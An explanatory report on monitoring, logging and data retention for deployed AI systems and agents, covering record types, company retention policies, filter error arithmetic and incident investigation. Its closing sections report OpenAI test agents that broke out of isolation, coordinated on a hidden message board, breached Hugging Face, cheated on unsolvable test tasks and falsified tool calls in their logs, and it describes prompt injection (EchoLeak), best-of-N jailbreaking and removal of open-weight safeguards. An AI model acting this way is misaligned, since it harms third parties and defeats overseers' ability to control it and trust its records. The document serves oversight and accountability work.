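# Monitoring and logging of deployed AI systems: what developers and regulators should be able to see

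## What does an AI system leave on record, and who holds it?

Logging a deployed AI system means automatically recording what it does, and when, while people are using it. Monitoring means having software or people examine those logs, or the live activity, for faults, misuse and harm. Engineers did both with ordinary software long before chatbots existed.

Developers, the companies that make and usually run AI models, already test them before release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives two reasons why that is not enough. The tests mostly take place in controlled settings, which leave out much of what real users do, and a model can give different answers to the same question.

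The records that could fill this gap contain personal details, since users tell chatbots about their illnesses and debts. They are also scattered among several parties, none of which has a complete picture. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual chain, in which a developer trains a model, a deployer adapts it for its own product or work (typically on a cloud company's computers), a user uses it, and a recipient is affected without having played any part in the process. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service chatbot, where one organisation supplies the model, another hosts it and a third adds its own knowledge and safety filters.

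An invented example helps distinguish these parties. A patient opens the booking assistant on her clinic's website and types that she has found a lump in her neck and would like an afternoon appointment. The assistant checks the calendar, offers Thursday at three, and emails her a confirmation. The clinic is the deployer. It built the assistant on a developer's model, which runs on computers the clinic rents from a cloud company.

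### The kinds of record

The most obvious record is the conversation, made up of the patient's messages (the inputs) and the assistant's answers (the outputs). Anyone looking into a complaint can see what she asked for and what she got. It is also the most sensitive record. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper about giving cyber defenders privileged access to AI, separates this kind of content from usage patterns (the number and timing of requests) and authentication data (logins, access keys). Login data can help a company spot an intruder without revealing what anyone wrote.

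Before the patient sends a first message, the model receives instructions, usually called the system prompt, which the patient never sees. Some may come from the developer and others from the clinic, which might tell the assistant to offer the earliest free slot and to send emergencies to a phone line. If the assistant books a patient with a worrying symptom into a routine slot, an investigator needs the system prompt to work out whether the model or the clinic's instructions were at fault.

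Many models also produce a reasoning trace, the text they write while working towards an answer. Here it might include a line on whether a neck lump counts as urgent. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) lists access to this text among developers' advantages over outsiders, who get only limited information about such systems. Even with access, it can be hard to tell how far a trace reflects what actually produced the answer.

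An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, often over many steps. The booking assistant is a simple example, and each request it makes to the calendar or email service is a tool call. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) note that the organization running an agent and the company providing a tool can both log a tool call, and that their logs serve different purposes. The clinic's log would better show how the calendar's reply affected what the assistant did next, while the email company's log would better show what its service sent and to whom.

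A model's public name does not reliably show which model answered a request, or under which settings. A company can change a system's behaviour by altering the system prompt, the safety filters or the routing of requests between models, without changing the name. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, checked nine companies that sell access to their own models. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had used the name "deepseek-chat" continuously since May 2024 while the model behind it went through several versions. All nine companies offer dated or versioned names, but only five document a way to pin a request to one fixed version. None publishes enough for an outsider to match an answer to the safety tests of the model that gave it. A single rater scored the companies from public documents and ordinary customer access, and a co-author audited the evidence. The findings therefore cover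 only what outsiders can check, and the companies may well hold better records internally.

Account and payment data show who the customer is and how heavily it uses the service. OpenAI puts them in a separate category from anything customers write. They would identify the clinic but reveal nothing about the lump.

A classifier is an automated filter that scores a message or conversation for a kind of content or risk. Microsoft runs classifiers over both prompts and answers, sorts what they find by category of harm and severity, and uses the results to look for recurring misuse. A high score is only a reason to look more closely. The last kind of record is the reviewer's decision, which shows what happened next, for example that a member of staff opened the flagged conversation and dismissed it or suspended the account. Without that record, nobody can tell later whether the company knew about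 a problem its filter had flagged.

### Recording, retaining, reviewing, sharing, acting

Arguments about monitoring tend to conflate five acts. Recording is creating the record. Retaining is keeping it after its immediate use. Reviewing is looking at it. Sharing is passing it to another party. Acting is doing something based on it, such as blocking an answer or closing an account.

The terms that AI companies offer business customers show that a system can record data but keep it only briefly, or keep it without letting people read it. When certain customers run a long request in the background with storage switched off, OpenAI writes the response to disk for roughly ten minutes so that the customer's software can collect it, then deletes it. Under another arrangement, Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, OpenAI keeps encrypted logs and scans the content with software, but excludes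 the logs from human review unless the law requires it. Under a third, Safety Retention, staff may read only the content that classifiers have flagged.

In the default mode described in its *Data retention*, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, may keep prompts and answers to look for abuse but does not share them with the model's developer. At Microsoft, both software and staff may analyse prompts and answers for misuse, and some customers can apply to change that.

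A record holder can share records without anyone acting on them, and can limit what it shares. Chan and colleagues distinguish the amount of detail in a record from the number of records the other party may open. The detail can be summary statistics, records without names, or records that identify people. The other party may be allowed to open all the records, those that match an approved search, or particular ones for which it has shown a compelling need. A regulator with summary statistics can learn how people use AI agents without having any reason to act on a particular user.

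The acts need not come in this order either. Chan and colleagues compare live monitoring to a filter in a messaging app that deletes a harmful message on the spot and keeps no copy. When the paper appeared, some cloud companies were already selling no-logging terms based on this kind of monitoring. But a live filter catches only what it can recognise at that moment. Someone who wants to know six months later why the assistant kept giving urgent cases routine slots will have no record to review.

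A clinic that tells patients "nobody reads your messages" may be truthful even if a copy stays on a server for a month. Similarly, a law that requires companies to keep logs does not by itself require anyone to look at them.

### Who holds what in the clinic's case

The table below assumes that the clinic reaches the model through the cloud company's own service, on default settings. It also assumes that the service is set up the way AWS does it, by copying the developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot enter, so the developer sees neither the logs nor the prompts. "Can hold" means that a party handles the record, and that its settings, policy or habits determine whether it keeps a copy. A real contract could change some of the entries.

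| Record | Clinic | Developer | Cloud company | Patient | Health regulator | Change if the clinic runs an open-weight model on its own machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages and answers | Can hold | Lacks | Can hold | Can hold | Lacks | Cloud company lacks them |
| Clinic's instructions to the model | Holds | Lacks | Can hold | Lacks | Lacks | Cloud company lacks them |
| Reasoning trace | Can hold | Lacks | Can hold | Lacks | Lacks | Only the clinic can hold it |
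| Tool calls | Can hold | Lacks | Can hold | Lacks | Lacks | Cloud company lacks them |
| Confirmation email | Holds | Lacks | Lacks | Holds | Lacks | None |
| Model version and settings | Holds in part | Lacks | Holds | Lacks | Lacks | Clinic holds the exact model file |
| Account and payment data for the model | Holds | Depends on the contract | Holds | Lacks | Lacks | No such account exists |
| Classifier scores | Lacks | Lacks | Can hold | Lacks | Lacks | None exist unless the clinic installs a filter |
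| Reviewers' decisions | Holds its own staff's | Lacks | Holds its own staff's | Lacks | Lacks | Only the clinic's staff review |

The regulator has no records of its own, so it depends on what others have kept and hand over. If the patient complains that the assistant should have sent her to the emergency line, the regulator would want the messages, instructions and tool calls from the clinic, and the model version and any classifier scores from the cloud company. Some of these records might not exist. According to Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · AI Practitioner*, a set of study notes on a personal technical site, AWS customers get a log of full prompts and answers only if they switch it on. AWS's own *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes automated checks, with content stored or reviewed only in limited circumstances.

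The patient, who has the most reason to complain, holds an email and whatever she saved from the screen. The email company, which is not in the table, holds the confirmation and the request to send it, but not the conversation that led to it. The developer's nearly empty column is perhaps the most surprising, because the developer is best placed to correct a fault in the model.

If the clinic had connected to OpenAI directly, OpenAI would by default have kept prompts and answers in its abuse logs for up to 30 days. Within a single cloud service, what the developer receives can also depend on the model. AWS offers three modes: one that writes nothing to lasting storage, the default, and one that passes prompts and answers to the developer. Customers who want Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 must normally accept the third, but other models in the same project remain under their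 own rules. If a safety classifier declines a request to Fable 5 and the customer's software falls back on the older Claude Opus 4.8, AWS does not share the Opus answer with Anthropic. A single conversation at the clinic could therefore end up only partly in the developer's records, and the patient would have no way of noticing.

### Running the model on the clinic's own machines

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a spectrum of release that includes open-weight models such as Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1, which people can run on their own computers, and models such as Claude 4, which customers can use only by sending requests to a company's service.

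If the clinic takes the second route, the developer and the cloud company both drop out of the table, which is a real gain for the patient, though the clinic would still need an email provider to deliver the email. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026), a test of open-weight models on data from long-running population studies, notes that this set-up sends no sensitive data to outside services and does not depend on a company's data-handling policies. The test covered only models that can run on high-end consumer hardware, so a clinic might have to settle for a weaker assistant.

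But the records that vanish include those that might have let an outsider notice a problem. Tse, Galeev and colleagues write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that once the weights are out, developers cannot monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace misuse to a source. This admission carries some weight because one of the two partners behind the framework is Z.AI, a Chinese company that itself publishes open models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that a company running its own model can check who its customers are and enforce its usage policies. The developer of an open-weight model can ship safety filters with the weights, but users can easily switch them off, and people have already further trained thousands of open models to disable their safeguards. The developer also cannot recall a model. If it finds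 a flaw, it can publish a corrected version and hope that the clinic installs it.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), developers can embed a watermark in a model's weights, and researchers are working on ways to tell whether one model derives from another. The report also warns that this kind of tracking raises privacy concerns. These methods help to identify the model involved in a harm, but they don't show what anyone typed into it. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies renting out computing power could notice very large deployments from the resources they consume. This would not detect a single clinic running a model on its own computer.

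The contrast is easy to overstate. Tse and colleagues concede that even companies running their own closed models see little of what downstream customers do with them, and the developer's column in the table above supports this. But a developer that could obtain a record by changing its terms, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, is in a different position from one that has no record within reach. In a clinic with honest staff, the lack of a reachable record mostly protects patients, but it would also protect someone using the same set-up to commit fraud.

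### What practitioners told NIST

The clinic is invented, but people who monitor AI systems professionally describe similarly scattered records. In April and May 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, held three workshops: one for 33 federal staff, one for 26 outside specialists and a larger one with 157 attendees. Rao and colleagues put the number of outside experts at about 200. They also give a total of over 250 participants, which is more than the attendance figures add up to. Alongside the workshops they reviewed 87 papers, starting from 23 and following citations and attendees' suggestions. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements by theme. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes. The result, published in March 2026, describes well what practitioners find difficult, but it cannot establish how common each difficulty is.

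The report sorts monitoring into six categories by what the observer wants to find out. The right-hand column applies each category to the clinic.

| NIST category | Question | What the clinic would need to look at |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Bookings, compared with what patients asked for |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Response times and outages |
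| Human factors | Is it clear to people, and of good quality? | Conversations in which patients gave up or misunderstood |
| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Logins and classifier scores |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Instructions, retention settings, reviewers' decisions |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether some groups of patients wait longer, across many clinics |

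Some categories are much more intrusive than others. The clinic can check for outages without opening a single message, but finding out where patients get confused more or less requires reading what they wrote, or having software read it. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop participants' comments than of the papers' content, and security made up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that human factors may be under-explored. In the clinic's case, no party holds the records needed to monitor large-scale impacts, because each sees only its own customers or patients.

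Parties at every point in the chain complain of poor visibility. Developers do not learn how people use their models unless a deployer monitors that use and reports back. Deployers cannot see what outside applications do with their data. Employers do not know which AI services their staff use on personal accounts. Even within one organisation, engineers struggle to assemble logs from systems spread over many machines. Pooling information would partly solve this, but Rao and colleagues report legal and commercial obstacles. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot lawfully share without consent, and confidentiality promises to business customers can also block sharing. Companies also have little incentive to volunteer information that makes their own products look bad.

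The report lists the risk that monitoring infringes security and privacy as a barrier in all six categories. One participant asked how to check a system's reliability from its logs "in a privacy preserving manner", and the workshops produced no settled answer. Removing names does not solve the problem. An incident report (a notice that an AI system caused or nearly caused harm) might well contain timestamps and details of what an agent did, and these can be enough for a third party to identify the user. If an incident report on the booking assistant omitted the patient's name but mentioned the clinic and Thursday at three, anyone who could see the appointment book could identify her. Leaving out the time as well would protect her better, but it would also remove the detail that an investigator needs to find the right entry in the clinic's log.

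## What do developers keep and review today?

An investigator also has to obtain that log entry before it is deleted. How long she has depends on which company holds the record, whether the account is personal or commercial, and whether a filter has flagged the conversation.

The table below compares OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as of autumn 2026. It covers personal accounts, except for the last two rows, which cover business customers. Most entries come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Google last revised its notice on 13 October 2026 and the accompanying Q&A on 26 October; the other two pages show no calendar date. OpenAI's training default and the lifetime of Claude's "Incognito" chats come from Tom's Guide's comparison of the policies, *Real people at AI companies may be reading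 your private chats*.

| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Until the user deletes it | As long as Anthropic reasonably needs it, unless the user deletes it first | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Deleted chat | Gone within 30 days, with exceptions for security, legal duties and chats already separated from the account | Gone within 30 days, with exceptions for legal duties, disputes and violations | Leaves the user's activity record, but any copy that a reviewer has read stays |
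| Temporary chat | Up to 30 days | Generally 30 days | 72 hours |
| Chat flagged by safety systems | Longer if security or the law requires; no fixed limit | Text up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 years | Longer if security or abuse prevention requires; no fixed limit |
| Chat read by a reviewer | No separate period on its retention page | No separate period on its retention page | Up to 3 years |
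| Use for training | Yes, unless the user opts out; never temporary chats | Only if the user allows it; never Incognito chats | Yes, while the "Keep activity" setting is on; never temporary chats |
| Business customers | No training on data sent by customers' software unless they opt in; abuse logs for up to 30 days | No training without explicit permission; flagged chats as for consumers | Separate terms; the employer's administrator controls the activity record |
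| Zero data retention | For approved customers, with exceptions | For eligible customers, with special rules for the strongest models | Not in the consumer app |

Only Google sets an expiry date on ordinary chats. By default, it deletes Gemini conversations after 18 months, while OpenAI keeps ChatGPT conversations indefinitely. But Google also gives users the least control over chats that a reviewer has read, because users cannot delete them. Google disconnects these chats from the user's account before sending them to outside contractors, but details in the text may still identify the user.

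Small user actions can greatly change these retention periods. If a Gemini user who has turned "Keep activity" off submits feedback on a single answer, Google may also collect her last 24 hours of chats, have specially trained staff review them, and keep them for up to three years. Anthropic keeps the data attached to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for five years. Deleting a ChatGPT chat doesn't delete a file from it that was saved to the user's library, so someone who deletes a conversation about a medical scan may still have the scan on OpenAI's servers.

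Users who consent to training also have their chats stored for longer. In 2025 Anthropic extended its 30-day period to five years for consumers who let it train on their chats, and it keeps that data in de-identified form. If a user later deletes a chat, Anthropic leaves it out of future training but does not remove it from training runs already in progress or models already trained. A court can override any of these schedules. In 2025, during OpenAI's dispute with the New York Times, a court ordered the company to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted.

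Paid personal subscriptions such as ChatGPT Plus and Claude Pro are consumer products, as Tom's Guide points out, so their subscribers get consumer terms, not business terms. Under both sets of terms, Anthropic keeps flagged chats for two years and the scores for seven.

### Zero data retention and its exceptions

Some business customers can get a stronger promise, zero data retention, which means the developer does not store their prompts and answers once it has replied. OpenAI offers this only to customers it has approved, and only for its API, the interface through which a customer's own software sends requests to a model. Those customers also become responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies. If the clinic from the previous section signed up, it would have to do some of the policing that OpenAI does for ordinary accounts.

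Zero data retention has several exceptions. OpenAI scans uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material and keeps any suspect image for manual review, regardless of the contract. Some features need storage to work, so if the clinic built its assistant on OpenAI's hosted service for agents, the content could stay there until the clinic deleted it, even with zero data retention switched on. Anything the model sends to an outside tool falls under that tool's policy. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for a particular model, after written notice. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, advises buyers to ask whether "zero" covers metadata and safety signals as well as prompts and answers.

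### Retention as a condition of access

In 2026, one developer, Anthropic, made data retention a condition of using its strongest models. Since 9 June, its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required that everything sent to or produced by Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability be stored for 30 days. This changed nothing for consumers, whose chats Anthropic already stored, but it affected organisations that had zero data retention, including those that use Claude through a cloud company.

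Anthropic argues that some attacks can't be detected from any single request. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for instance, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. A filter that discards each request after checking it may never connect these attempts, or the requests in an espionage campaign spread over many sessions and accounts. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained text. A small group of approved reviewers can open it through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and every access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

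Many customers refused these terms or struggled with them. Willing reports that Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models, and that banks, hospitals and law firms could not reconcile the rule with their duties of confidentiality. On 19 August, OpenAI previewed an alternative in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). It is a version of Private Safety Processing that looks for patterns across related requests while the content stays in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI staff see the category and severity of an alert but not the text. The announcement refers only to "some recent frontier-model deployments" that required retention, but Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) names Anthropic.

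Anthropic made a concession on 1 September. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a similar design, developed with more than 100 organisations. Customers can hold the logs in their own cloud accounts, Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of traffic, and the flags go to the customer's staff. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists models designated as late as 9 November 2026, the default minimum retention is still 30 days, so Willing's headline that Anthropic dropped the requirement is an overstatement. Until the new system is ready, eligible customers may use the Fable models with zero retention, but only for their own internal business applications, which might well exclude a booking assistant that talks to patients. Anthropic can also withdraw the option.

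Under both new systems, somebody still keeps the conversations. OpenAI requires customers who combine zero data retention with Private Safety Processing to set up their own storage. For example, a patient's messages could be stored in a clinic's cloud account because the clinic chose "zero" retention. This is probably an improvement for the patient, since the clinic already has a duty of confidentiality and fewer strangers can read her messages. The arrangement works best against a rogue employee or a thief with stolen login details, because the customer wants to catch both. It works less well if the customer is the wrongdoer, since Anthropic's flags would then go to the customer. Both companies reduce this problem, but don't remove it, by limiting the offer to customers they consider eligible and keeping the ability to cut off access.

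### From a score to a ban

Most conversations are never read by a person. The fullest public account of what happens to the rest is OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026). The first checks are automated. Classifiers score the text, blocklists catch known terms, and hash-matching compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known illegal images. OpenAI sometimes acts at this stage without anyone reading the conversation, typically by warning the user or blocking the answer.

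A second automated pass can then check more closely what the first one flagged. OpenAI lists reasoning models, which are slower and more expensive to run, among its detection tools, but does not explain the order in which it uses them. It is cheaper to run a simple classifier over everything and give the slower model only the flagged conversations, with more of the surrounding text. That context can make a message more or less worrying. A question about how long a body takes to decompose is less worrying after forty messages about the plot of a detective novel, and more worrying after forty messages about a neighbour.

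Trained staff review the flags that remain, reading the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any pattern in the account's behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, find a breach of the rules, or pass the case on for more detailed review. According to BGR's *OpenAI Monitors ChatGPT Chats To Keep Everyone Safe*, OpenAI had already said in August 2025 that chats suggesting physical harm to others might reach human reviewers.

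OpenAI's penalties range from a warning to a ban. It considers how serious the breach was and whether the user has committed others before, according to its *Transparency & content moderation*. A ban can extend to the user's other accounts, and OpenAI tries to stop banned users from opening new ones. It investigates cases with signs of serious real-world harm more deeply and refers a few of them to the police. Banned users can appeal, and OpenAI promises to reverse the ban if the appeal succeeds. It says it "may" tell users why it banned them, but doesn't promise to.

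Google's reviewers read chats to improve answers as well as for safety. They rate the answers in a subset of ordinary conversations and write better ones. Users can stop this for future chats by turning off "Keep activity", but Google may still have people read those chats to protect its users and the public. Tom's Guide reports that Copilot users can't opt out of human review completely either, because Microsoft wants to be able to investigate suspected violations.

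### The arithmetic of rare threats

OpenAI gives no error rates in its account of this process, so these numbers are illustrative. Suppose people hold 100 million conversations a day with a chatbot, and 100 of those conversations contain a real threat of violence. The first filter catches 90% of the real threats and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. The second filter keeps 90% of the real threats it receives and only 1% of the false alarms.

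| Stage | Real threats | Harmless conversations | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 99,999,900 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| After the first filter | 90 | about 100,000 | about 1 in 1,100 |
| After the second filter | 81 | about 1,000 | about 1 in 13 |

Because harmless conversations outnumber threats by a million to one, a filter that wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in a thousand is still mistaken in more than 99.9% of its flags. If 100,000 of the 100 million conversations involved fraud, a more common offence, the same filter would catch 90,000 of them and raise roughly 100,000 false alarms, so nearly half its flags would be right. A developer's success against fraud is therefore weak evidence of how well it can find someone planning a shooting.

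The second filter makes human review practical. At ten minutes a case, checking every flag from the first filter would take about 2,100 people working eight-hour days, compared with about 23 to check only what the second filter passes on. But the second filter also misses nine more threats, which brings the total to 19 out of 100. Since 12 of every 13 cases the reviewers see would be harmless, they may start to mistake real threats for false alarms.

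After both filters, human reviewers still see about 1,000 harmless conversations a day, or 365,000 a year. If they wrongly upheld 1% of those flags, ten people a day would be penalized despite having done nothing wrong. The other 99,000 people whom the first filter wrongly flagged each day would never know, but their records might still be kept longer. Anthropic's two-year and seven-year retention periods apply to chats that its automated systems flag as violations, and the company doesn't mention deleting a chat sooner if a reviewer clears it. If a classifier flagged a novelist's murder scene, Anthropic could keep it for two years.

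The two filters are unlikely to err independently, as the figures above assume they do. A harmless conversation that fools the first is more likely to fool the second. Crime fiction and black humour will confuse both, especially if the developer trained them on similar examples. Suppose the second filter wrongly keeps 20% of the first one's false alarms instead of 1%. Reviewers would then receive about 20,000 harmless conversations a day, only about one case in 250 would be real, and the developer would need more than 400 reviewers instead of 23. Overlap is less damaging to the detection of real threats, because if both filters recognise the same obvious ones, the second will discard fewer of the 90 that the first caught.

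The obvious way to keep the second filter from repeating the first one's mistakes is to give it different evidence, such as the earlier conversation or the account's history. This is the best argument for retention, because a company that has deleted the history can't use it to clear innocent users or catch guilty ones. It doesn't settle how long the company should keep the history, or whether the company itself has to hold it.

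### What review has caught

The most detailed recent evidence is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse.

One group, which Anthropic labels GTG-20006, spied on military and diplomatic targets, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic thinks the group is Russian and connects it with the hacking group known as Midnight Blizzard. It used AI agents to check whether security products were detecting its malware and, if so, to rewrite the malware until it went undetected. It also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests' traffic to its own servers. Anthropic counted more than 20 target organisations. The group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North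 African government agency.

Another set of cases involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. One affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and access keys that developers had left inside. Another broke into a software company and extracted the data of roughly 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In one instance, an attacker used a stolen AI access key for about three weeks to target other organisations. This supports Anthropic's case for looking at patterns over time, because requests sent with a stolen key appear to come from a legitimate customer, and the sign of theft is a sudden change in that customer's behaviour.

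In both cases, review found serious misuse, but only after the attackers had taken large amounts of data. The cases don't show how much the 30-day rule adds, because almost all the misuse in the report took place on Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which the rule does not cover. The one exception was an attempt at illicit distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers to copy its abilities. Anthropic credits the built-in safeguards of Fable and Mythos for the lack of malicious hacking on them. That may be right, but Fable 5 had only been available since June, and undetected misuse would not appear in the report.

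OpenAI has published comparable findings on child sexual exploitation, describing users who tried to coax its models into writing sexual stories about minors by presenting the stories as fiction. In this area, its experts look at a conversation only after a classifier has flagged it. The company bans the accounts and also reports those involving apparent abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. OpenAI describes a recurring type of abuse, so outsiders have less to check than in Anthropic's accounts of particular groups.

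In both cases the developer chose what to publish. Anthropic acknowledges this and calls its examples notable rather than typical. Neither company reports how many threats it missed, and rare ones would be very hard to count. In the illustration above, the first filter misses ten threats a day among the nearly 100 million conversations it does not flag. Staff who read a random million of those would have about a one in ten chance of finding any missed threat. Reviewing the conversations that the second filter discarded would be more efficient, since they include nine real threats and about 99,000 false alarms, but staff would still have to read about 11,000 harmless conversations for each threat they found.

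## What records are needed to reconstruct what an AI agent did?

Reading conversations reveals harm only if they contain some sign of it, and they often don't when an AI system can take actions. Suppose the clinic's booking assistant cancels one patient's appointment to make room for another, then tells the second patient that she has Thursday at three. Nothing in that conversation looks wrong, and the first patient finds out about the cancellation when she arrives.

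To explain this, an investigator would first want the tool calls and the calendar's responses. If the calendar wrongly listed the slot as free, the calendar was at fault. If it listed the slot as taken and the assistant cancelled the booking anyway, the investigator would need to know whether the clinic had allowed the assistant to cancel appointments or only to make them. She would also need the exact model version, because a fault introduced by Monday's update would need a different fix from one that was always there.

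It can be hard to establish who asked for the action. The assistant might pass calendar work to a second agent, whose log would begin with the assistant's instruction. The original request could have come from the patient, a receptionist, or text that an attacker had hidden in an email for the assistant to obey (a prompt injection). An investigator can trace the request to its source only if each agent, session and request has an identifier that every log along the way repeats. Chan and colleagues list agent identifiers as one of three ways to make agents visible, alongside live monitoring and activity logs.

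### What developers would have to keep

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, start from the possible causes of an incident and ask which records would confirm or rule out each one. They sort the causes into three groups, an approach borrowed from accident investigation in fields such as aviation. System factors, such as training data or the system prompt, are present wherever the agent runs. Contextual factors, such as a vague request or a broken tool, depend on the occasion. Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or carry out something properly. They use "cognitive" to describe visible behaviour and do not claim that agents think as people do.

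The cancelled appointment could belong to any of these groups. The system prompt might have prioritized filling urgent requests above everything else, the calendar might have failed to return the existing booking, or the assistant might have misread it. Each problem needs a different fix, and a reader can't tell which one occurred from an incident report that records only that an AI cancelled an appointment.

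Ezell and colleagues separate what belongs in an incident report from more sensitive material that developers and deployers should keep but hand over only if investigators ask.

| Kind of record | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that reveal nothing about the user | All inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, with times, location data and identifiers for the session, component and (anonymised) user |
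| System documentation and access | Links to public documents, the exact version, non-sensitive settings | Training methods and data, test results, changes between versions, and a secure way to examine the system itself |
| Tools | Name, version, what the tool lets the agent do, what login it needs | What the agent did or tried to do, what came back, how it got access, and the tool's state before, during and after |

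Activity logs have to cover an agent's scaffolding and the state of its tools as well as the model. Scaffolding is the ordinary software that assembles prompts, passes on tool calls and filters answers. If it drops an error message before the message reaches the model, the model's log will show the agent continuing as if nothing had gone wrong, and only the scaffolding's log would show the error. Similarly, an agent's log may show that it paid for a basket of shopping without showing that the basket already held something from an earlier session.

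Recording the model's version and settings lets investigators try to rerun the incident. A model's answers vary partly because it picks its words with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. With the same version, temperature and random seed, investigators have a better chance of reproducing the behaviour. They can then remove one suspected cause, such as the hidden text in an email, and see whether the behaviour stops.

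Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email extract confidential data. Public information shows that Copilot's safeguards stopped neither the hidden instructions nor the leak, but not whether the model mistook the instructions for the user's own request or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. The logs and reasoning trace might show which happened. The paper tests its framework only on this case, without the private records it recommends, so its list is a reasoned proposal that hasn't been proven to be the minimum needed.

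### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies had extensive logs, but at first neither knew what had happened. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and still could not tell which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI named its own models five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

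According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, its staff found Hugging Face login details on 20 July among files they had preserved. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. It had also come across the name of an OpenAI server. Hugging Face's logs could show what had reached its systems, and OpenAI's could show which agents had been active, but the companies needed details that appeared in both to connect them. Nobody had designed those details as identifiers, and a more careful intruder might have left none.

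METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of the agents themselves. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI had given the agents a hacking test called ExploitGym and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to use a shared internal service as a message board, and posted over 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

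METR could produce these figures because it could check a copy of the message board against about 1,300 transcripts, each containing the actions and reasoning of a single agent. The investigators randomly sampled 100 messages and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

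The links between agents also made it harder to tell who had set the task. OpenAI had set the original exercises, but agents on the board then assigned work to each other. Of 30 runs that METR picked at random, nine had at some point received assignments that led back to a single coordinating agent. Those agents' opening instructions alone could not have explained why they abandoned the exercise.

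Names were also a difficulty, because the agents chose their own and METR was at first unsure whether each name always referred to the same agent. After at least one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published keys for this purpose, though one apparently acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

OpenAI also linked the messages to the test tasks. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. This fits METR's finding that the agents were mostly looking for ways to cheat on tasks they could not solve.

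### What the logs could not settle

The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but none for individual actions. METR had to reconstruct the times of those actions, and checked its method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI retrieved exact times. Most transcripts were also missing a small amount of activity, partly because resets of the agents' computing environments had wiped it. The investigators think they had a bit over 90% of what the agents did on the board. They never learned why a large share of the runs ended at about the same time on 12 July.

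The records may also have been altered. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator powers over the service that hosted it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed much, but can't rule it out.

The two August reports are hard to reconcile on falsified tool calls. METR found clear evidence of them in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, where the transcript showed one command but the agent had run another. All the examples were small and obvious tests, although subtler ones would have been harder to find. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both claims could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different copy, but METR believed it had the real transcripts, and OpenAI's statement does not explain the difference. The tool provider's own log, where there is one,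 could help resolve the discrepancy.

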